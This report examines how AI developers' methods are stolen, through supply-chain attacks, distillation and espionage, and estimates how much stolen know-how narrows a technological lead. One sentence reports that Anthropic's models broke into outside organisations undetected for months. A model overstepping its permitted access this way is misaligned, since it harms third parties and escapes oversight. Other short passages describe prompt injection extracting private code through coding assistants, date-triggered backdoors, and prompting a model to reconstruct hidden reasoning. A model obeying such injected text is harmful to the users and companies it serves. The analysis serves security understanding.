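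Programmers build much of their software from free packages that other people maintain, so an attacker who tampers with one popular package can reach everyone who installs it. Two such attacks affected OpenAI in the spring of 2026. In one, a group linked to North Korea tampered with Axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). An automated process at OpenAI downloaded the malicious version. *OpenAI Confirms Breach After Supply Chain Attack Compromises Employee Devices* (2026) reports that in mid-April OpenAI had to replace the certificates that prove its Mac programs are genuine.

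The other attack came from a criminal group called TeamPCP. On 11 May it released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The files carried a worm that stole credentials, which the attackers used to spread it to more projects. The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices and copied credentials from some of the code repositories the employees could open. OpenAI said it lost only limited credential material and no intellectual property, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

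Mistral AI, a French developer, lost more in the same campaign. Someone apparently from TeamPCP offered nearly 450 of its repositories on a hackers' forum for $25,000, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. The attackers said the repositories held five gigabytes of internal code for training, refining, testing and deploying models. Mistral confirmed the breach but said these were not its core repositories and its research environments were safe.

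It is unclear how much Mistral lost, because sellers of stolen code have reason to exaggerate its value and victims have reason to play it down. An intelligence service could have bid in the sale under a false name, so a state can obtain stolen code without taking part in the theft.

### Through a company's own AI tools

A coding assistant that can search all of an AI company's code may show an employee code from a project she is not allowed to open. Outsiders can exploit the same broad access by hiding instructions in material the assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection. In 2025 researchers used this technique to extract code and keys from private repositories through GitHub's assistant. Attackers have injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, according to CrowdStrike findings summarised in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked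 Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026).

A more elaborate attack would poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or date triggers it to leak secrets. Anthropic researchers showed that part of this is possible by training models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Practitioners at frontier developers told the RAND team that they worry about such an attack, although real examples of attacks on AI systems are still scarce.

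In July 2026, independent security researchers from the group Hacktron got into OpenAI's code by combining several routes. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they found a flaw in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum, and asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a program to exploit it. The first attempts failed, but Anthropic released a newer version of Claude that evening, and by the next day the new version had written a working program.

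Some of the login tokens on the forum's server belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. The researchers could use an employee's ChatGPT account to read files in a private code repository called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems said Monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The researchers stopped once they realised what they could reach, though a hostile group would have had no reason to. They suggested a harmless edit as proof and told OpenAI, which found "limited reads" of private material and restricted what the forum's tokens could do.

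### How experts rated the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study on 20 July 2026, but its expert ratings come mainly from a May 2025 workshop. Ten specialists met in San Francisco for two days, and ten more took part separately. They judged whether each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to a state's top-priority operation, could feasibly use each route. The RAND team combined the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each about their reasoning.

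The participants consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. They also considered several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs: exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, deception of staff and tampered software packages. These routes succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. Tampering with hardware seemed much harder for weak attackers, since it usually requires access to factories or deliveries.

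Expert ratings are useful here because nobody has good statistics on stolen AI methods. Specialists can draw on experience that never became public, and can identify a weakness before anyone exploits it. But the scores measure only how many participants thought a route feasible, not how often attackers use it, how likely it is to succeed or how much it would yield. The published study also doesn't give the scores for individual routes, so readers cannot see how much the experts agreed on each one.

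A different group of experts might have ranked the threats differently. RAND's breakdown lists four in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence and only one in AI research. One is low for a study of insights, because judging whether a rival could rebuild a method from a casual remark requires knowledge of AI research. Participants' backgrounds clearly influenced their opinions about defences. Those from intelligence mostly thought soundproofed and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the cost. The ratings also predate the model that Hacktron used, so they may understate what attackers with modest skills can now do.

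Most of the known breaches at AI companies began with a software flaw, stolen credentials or a tampered package rather than a recruited employee. The experts could still be right to worry about people, because break-ins often leave traces in computer logs and a conversation over dinner does not. The public record would therefore contain more break-ins even if conversations had done more damage.

### Who breaks into technology companies

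CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 per cent of states' targeted intrusions into the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. One of these groups tried common passwords against more than 340 mostly American organisations in various industries.

A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima carried out 47 per cent of states' hands-on operations, in which a person works inside the victim's systems instead of relying on malware alone. This percentage and the Chinese one have different bases, so they cannot be added together. Criminals carried out 65 per cent of all hands-on operations against the sector, so the North Korean group's share of the total was at most about one-sixth.

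Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, gets its members hired for remote technical jobs under false identities, with the help of AI and American front companies. CrowdStrike believes the main aim is to earn money for the North Korean government. Still, an AI developer that hired one of these workers would give a North Korean agent an employee's access to its systems, and the agent could later be ordered to steal code or know-how.

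These figures do not measure theft from AI developers, because they cover the much wider technology sector and many of the intrusions probably had other aims. One China-linked group targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that may have given it access to government communications. Other groups targeted technology companies to reach their customers. eWeek notes that the White House's April 2026 accusation, which China rejected, concerned distillation rather than break-ins.

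In its summary of the findings, CrowdStrike calls AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" for China, an inference from the country's industrial goals. It headlined its press release "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", a much stronger claim that the published figures do not establish. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious.

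Across all industries, CrowdStrike reported 38 per cent more China-linked intrusions in 2025 than a year earlier, and 130 per cent more incidents linked to North Korea. Some of the increase could reflect better detection. CrowdStrike can count only the intrusions it detects and can attribute, and an American security company is unlikely to publicise operations by American intelligence. The public learned of the NSA's break-in at Huawei, for example, from Snowden's documents.

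### Thefts that nobody reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. OpenAI and Mistral were both breached in 2026, but neither has reported losing weights. Weights have, however, leaked after developers shared them. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of Mistral's older models.

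The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place and working, so the owner finds out only if a system recorded the copying and someone examines the record. Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022, and Google did not question him until December 2023. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic discovered only through an audit in late July 2026 that its own models had broken into outside organisations as early as April.

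A victim that discovers an intrusion may still not know how or when it happened. In 2024, a US government review board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when intruders had obtained the Microsoft key they used to forge logins. The State Department, one of the affected customers, had been the first to notice the intrusion.

Victims may also keep quiet about the breaches they find. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from *The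 New York Times*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee at the time, had warned the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China's government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

American law often allows companies to keep these thefts secret. State data breach laws mainly protect personal information, which a training method does not contain. Publicly traded companies must disclose cyber incidents they judge important to investors, but private companies have no such general duty. A company may also stay silent because it fears losing customers or does not want competitors to learn which of its projects were worth stealing.

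The less likely a theft is to become public, the less a lack of reported cases proves. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others, five thefts would all stay hidden about a third of the time. With a four-in-five chance, that would happen only about once in 3,000 times. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably higher for weights than for methods. Someone stealing weights has to move a very large file out of the company, and anyone who later offers the model to the public risks having it recognised. Someone can take a method that fits into a sentence without being noticed, and a competitor who uses it can plausibly say that its own researchers thought of it. The lack of reported cases is therefore better evidence that thefts of weights have been rare than that thefts of methods have.

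## Copying a model through its answers

A company can also learn from a rival by using the rival's model as a customer would and training its own model on the answers, without breaking in or recruiting anyone. This technique is called distillation. In 2026, American officials publicly accused Chinese companies of using it to steal, and China's government replied that it was normal practice in the industry.

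### How distillation works

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described how to train a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible answer. These probabilities hold more information than the answer alone. If a teacher identifies a picture as a wolf but gives husky a 30 per cent chance and lorry almost none, the student also learns that wolves look more like huskies than lorries. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough for this method to work, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

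The current dispute is about a simpler method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The distiller chooses an ability that its own model lacks, such as repairing faulty code, and writes thousands of tasks that require it.
2. A program sends the tasks to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. The distiller throws out the bad answers, for example by running the repaired code to see whether it works.
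4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pre-training.
5. It tests the result, looks for weak spots and writes more tasks.

The stronger model can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts at them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude as a grader.

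A student model usually learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but their developers often hide this text from customers, partly to prevent distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student model can still learn from it.

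### What the student learns

Distillation can transfer behaviour, patterns of reasoning and skill at chosen tasks. A student model can learn how to lay out a proof, when to search the web, or how to recover after a program fails. Lambert says in Interconnects that distillation can help a developer improve very quickly at something it has no training process for. But researchers have also seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

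A company that trains a student on a teacher's answers does not get the teacher's weights or training code, or learn why the teacher's training worked. For example, answers to coding problems do not reveal that the teacher learned to code better after training on mathematics first, a finding of the *K2-Horizon* team. With only the answers, the company may have to collect more when a better teacher appears.

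Even so, a distilled model can outperform the model it was distilled from. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

Safeguards may not transfer at all. A model trained on another model's answers learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the training material includes refusals, and whoever trains it decides what to include. Anthropic considers missing safeguards a national security risk, especially when a company publishes the new model's weights.

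### The accusations

American companies had suspected DeepSeek since at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to it extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for programmers. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

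On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
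| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

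Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, and that other companies had seen the same behaviour in some cases. It did not publish the underlying records. The counts may also be less exact than they look because the requests were mixed.

The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign actors, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. He said they were also using jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is a valid part of AI development, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. He did not name specific Chinese models.

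On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI of using millions of requests to collect billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

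The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. Their summary says the extraction took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness", and a later passage says the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Both are judgements about what the government knew, and neither says it directed the activity. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

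At least one detailed claim in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later published updated versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the lists of models, but it does not disprove the general charge.

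### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies call the $5.6 million cost figure for DeepSeek's model "misleading" because it leaves out the "true cost" of the data that, they allege, the company obtained by distilling American models. When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, many people took that figure to be the whole cost of building a model close to the best American ones.

The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the total covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The number was therefore not the full cost of developing V3, whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

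The agencies did not estimate the missing cost, and its size depends on what "true cost" means. The price of the answers may have been small. Lambert assumes up to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would contain at most 3.75 billion tokens. These would cost about $56,000 at $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 price for the output of its mid-range models. DeepSeek would have needed a hundred times as many exchanges to double its $5.6 million figure. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's count excludes exchanges with other companies' models and any traffic it missed, and DeepSeek may have used the counted exchanges for a later model.

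"True cost" could also mean what American companies spent on building models that can give such answers. That sum is far larger, but developers do not usually count other people's research in their own training costs. Other American companies, for example, do not include what Google spent on developing the transformer.

### China's answer and the companies' replies

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day, calling the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few companies.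 It also objected to the "broad geographical restrictions" in some American companies' user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. The ministry had already rejected similar claims in July.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weaker, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An American company can collect answers from such a model without a false account. In its statement, the ministry did not address the alleged false accounts.

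In private, Chinese officials were somewhat more flexible. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes July talks in Chengdu at which US officials raised the issue. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

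None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated text.

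Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Even if that is true, Moonshot could have collected answers from Claude and gained little from them.

### Whether this is espionage

The public evidence points to deceptive use of a commercial service rather than state-sponsored espionage. The companies' copying of answers would count as state-sponsored espionage only if the material was secret and a state directed or knowingly supported the copying.

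A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because the developer sells them to anyone who opens an account. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that trade secret law is therefore very unlikely to cover distillation as the companies describe it. The nearest precedent he discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. But those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the plaintiff also alleged that the defendants had copied its code.

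Hidden reasoning has a better claim to secrecy, since developers take steps to conceal it and no customer has a right to see it. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning. VOA reported in December that OpenAI had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and had linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. If such an attempt succeeded, it would look much more like theft of a trade secret. A reconstruction that the model produces on request is harder to classify, because it may not match the text the developer hid.

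The evidence of deceit is stronger. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the distillers used thousands of false accounts to get something the company had refused to sell them. That might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Returning under a false identity after a ban is different. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to reach protected records. But a model's ordinary answers do not become secret because someone obtained them by deceit.

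Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a breach of contract. If doing so to train a competing model counted as theft, the charge would apply to xAI as well as Moonshot, and possibly to much of the industry. Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns used large-scale fraud, and that the results can reach China's armed forces, which have bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. The fraud does make the conduct different. The military use may justify an American government response, but it does not change what the distillers did, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about American companies that supply the Pentagon.

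The evidence that the state directs this copying is weak. The Reuters investigation in The Straits Times examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But a government can promote a technique without ordering anyone to open false accounts. State ownership is also inconclusive. WireScreen (2026), which analyses Chinese corporate records, traced 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, but the national pension fund accounted for 7.4 percentage points of that and none of the 18 held its shares directly.

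There is also some evidence against state direction. China's Ministry of State Security has warned the public that third-party services selling access to American models may expose users to spying, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. It would be odd for a government to discourage the use of these services while running a campaign through them, though different parts of a government can act against each other's aims. The American agencies allege only that the Chinese government is aware of the distillation, which would amount to toleration at most. Evidence that an official had paid or instructed a distiller would change that assessment.

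### How much the answers add

Nobody outside the accused companies knows how much distillation improved their models. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of comparable training examples, and he thought ten times that amount would be reasonable. The two companies could therefore have meaningfully improved their post-training, though MiniMax received most of the material.

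He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Sokhansanj draws a wider conclusion from the same number, pointing out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models although it used Claude far less than the other two companies. This is suggestive, but DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, or hidden its use of Claude better.

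No amount of copied text can replace reinforcement learning, in which the student model learns from its own attempts at a task. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power, so a developer that distils still needs chips, as well as engineers who can run the process. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese companies are good at reinforcement learning, which would also explain why they can make use of the answers they collect.

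The agencies' phrase "critical core" implies a much larger effect, but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and published no measurements to support it. Lambert doubted that distillation was a crucial factor even in post-training. Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, while Lambert develops open models, which depend heavily on AI-generated data. Just Security, which wants sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

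Chinese developers have good reasons to distil. Using a foreign model through an intermediary gives them more computing power, and Lambert considers it far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Good training material can also be hard to buy. One Chinese team said the local data suppliers it had tried were a waste of time because their quality was poor, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*.

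How Chinese developers fare after American companies block the campaigns could provide better evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking them would have a nearer-term effect on some developers, because it interferes with the post-training of intermediate releases, whereas the large pre-training runs for flagship models depend more on access to chips. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model in November. But the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres the same month, so later delays will be hard to attribute to either measure. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare them. An outside laboratory could do this with its own set of answers, which would at least show how much such data can improve a model.

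### Defences against distillation

A developer cannot simply withhold its model's answers, because it earns money by selling them, but it can try to recognise distillers. A single request often looks innocent, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on such a request coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

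Developers can also check customers' identities more carefully and share information about suspicious accounts. Sharing matters because a distiller can spread its requests over several companies' models, so each company sees only part of the campaign. Competitors may worry that this cooperation breaks antitrust law, and Sokhansanj proposes a narrow legal exemption for it.

Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Developers can hide or shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or add controlled noise to the output. Noise and shorter reasoning can also make the model less useful to honest customers. In October, Anthropic introduced a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

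The agencies also suggest that developers give suspected distillers weaker answers, or switch them to a less capable model, without telling them, because a warning would prompt a distiller to move to another account. But an ordinary business that uses a model heavily can look like a distiller, and The Next Web notes that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but this helps only if the developer can tell these users apart from distillers.

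The American government has also threatened penalties. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Zhou reports that the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October. Penalties might deter a large company with foreign customers, but they would not stop resellers from opening new accounts.

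Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely while a model is on sale to other companies' programmers. A developer could offer its best models only inside its own products, where it has more control over what users can do. But it would lose the income from everyone who builds on those models, and Lambert does not expect any leading developer to accept that soon.

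## How far stolen know-how closes a technological lead

A rival that copies a model's answers gains some of the model's abilities, whereas a rival that steals the methods behind it can improve every model it trains afterwards. Some analysts conclude that a few thefts could wipe out most of the lead American developers have over Chinese ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. Better methods make up much of the lead.
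2. A thief can copy them cheaply.
3. The thief can put them to use.
4. The leader does not soon regain the distance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about its security, made the strongest case that stolen know-how could close the American lead in *Lock Down the Labs* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He expected American companies to be years ahead in methods by default, and thought this lead could be equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute. By comparison, he guessed that American limits on chip exports raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and said that poor protection of these secrets was probably China's most likely way to stay competitive.

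*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. It assumes that a spy would need to take only about one kilobyte a month, out of the ten most useful kilobytes that a leading company produced in that time, whereas stealing model weights would mean moving about two terabytes. Dean estimates that around 1,000 employees at the leading American company have broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain them.

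However, Dean did not expect leaked methods to be enough for China to catch up. He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of those employees, or five people, were already passing on secrets, and still put China about six months behind until it steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027. In the scenario, China lags largely because it is short of compute.

### The effective-compute calculation

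Researchers combine methods and compute in a single measure called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a developer that adopts it doubles its effective compute.

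According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8.

A rival one year behind in methods and with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail 28-fold in effective compute (2.8 from methods × 10 from compute). If it stole all of the leader's methods and used them equally well, it would still trail 10-fold.

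Converting these gaps to months requires an estimate of how fast the leader is advancing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put growth at about threefold a year for methods and fivefold for the compute used in frontier training, or fifteenfold combined. The lead in months is then 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(15), so a 28-fold gap is a lead of about 15 months and a 10-fold gap about 10 months.

A thief who copies a year of the leader's research closes the gap by less than five months, because much of the leader's progress comes from buying more chips. The gain is the same whatever the difference in compute. A rival with as much compute as the leader would go from nearly five months behind to level, and one with a hundredth as much would go from 25 months behind to about 20.

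### Newer estimates of progress in methods

The eight-month figure, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate as 8.4 months, from 231 models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range corresponds to an annual gain of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold.

Some later estimates are similar. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

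Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar ability and finds yearly reductions in the training compute needed from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, though it describes the method as quite unreliable. Ho's best guess is also about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He tried to include post-training, which most earlier estimates capture poorly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, the kind of progress that matters most to a follower.

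The result of the worked example depends heavily on which estimate is used. In each row below, the rival starts one year behind the leader in methods and has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Lag before the theft | Lag after the theft | Share of the lag removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 16 months | 12 months | About a quarter |
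| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 15 months | 10 months | About a third |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 14 months | 7 months | Half |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 14 months | 5 months | Nearly two-thirds |

Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets could be worth 10 times more compute also depends on how fast methods improve. American companies would need a lead in methods of more than two years at the eight-month pace, but only one year at Ho's pace.

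Even so, a thief could not copy everything these estimates measure. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A stolen recipe may describe how to filter or generate the data, but the thief would still have to pay for the work. Stealing the datasets themselves would avoid that cost, but they are far larger than Dean's kilobyte.

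It is unclear how much of the progress in AI algorithms was ever secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing LSTMs with transformers, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla finding about how to balance model size and data. The inventors published both, so nobody needed to steal them. But the study extrapolates from small experiments to models that used about 100,000 times more compute. It also leaves out gains from data and post-training, which may make up most of what developers now keep secret.

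### The compute gap

A rival needs chips to use a stolen training recipe, and chips are scarce in China. One of the country's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects a rise to 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI also estimated in November that the site had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This 14-fold gap equals about a year of progress at the growth rates RAND uses.

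Comparing two sites does not show how much compute each country has. A developer can spread its work over several data centres, and Chinese companies have also used computers abroad, although the United States restricted this in November.

China's difficulties in making chips suggest that the gap will last. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that it will have 11 times as much by 2028. AI chips require this fast memory. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028.

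But Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could produce itself until at least 2028. A change in American trade policy could therefore narrow the gap more than stealing a year's worth of methods would.

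### Whether a method works as well for the thief

The worked example assumes that a method helps every developer equally, but some methods give larger gains to developers with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency in a small training run and multiplies it by a thousand in a very large one.

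The transformer behaves somewhat like this. Epoch AI reports that it was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in experiments with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. A 30-fold increase in compute raised the gain about fourfold. If that held generally, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a gain about 2.6 times smaller from such a method. Few methods are likely to be this sensitive to scale, but with those that are, the thief in the example would remain more than 10-fold behind.

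A shortage of compute can also make stolen knowledge more valuable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, found that the most important ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A rival with few chips can run few such experiments, so it saves a great deal of compute if it learns which ideas worked and which failed.

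DeepSeek's success shows how far good methods can compensate for fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe its V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, despite using about a tenth of the compute and budget for training. They attribute this at least partly to better methods, including distillation. But analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Few small companies, and not many governments, could afford to replicate its work even with stolen methods.

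Even with enough chips, a thief may lack skills that nobody has written down. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, note that the American industrial spies who visited Britain around 1800 looked for new machines and for skilled workers to run and maintain them. The Soviet Union often struggled to use the Western technology it stole, and many acquisitions led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

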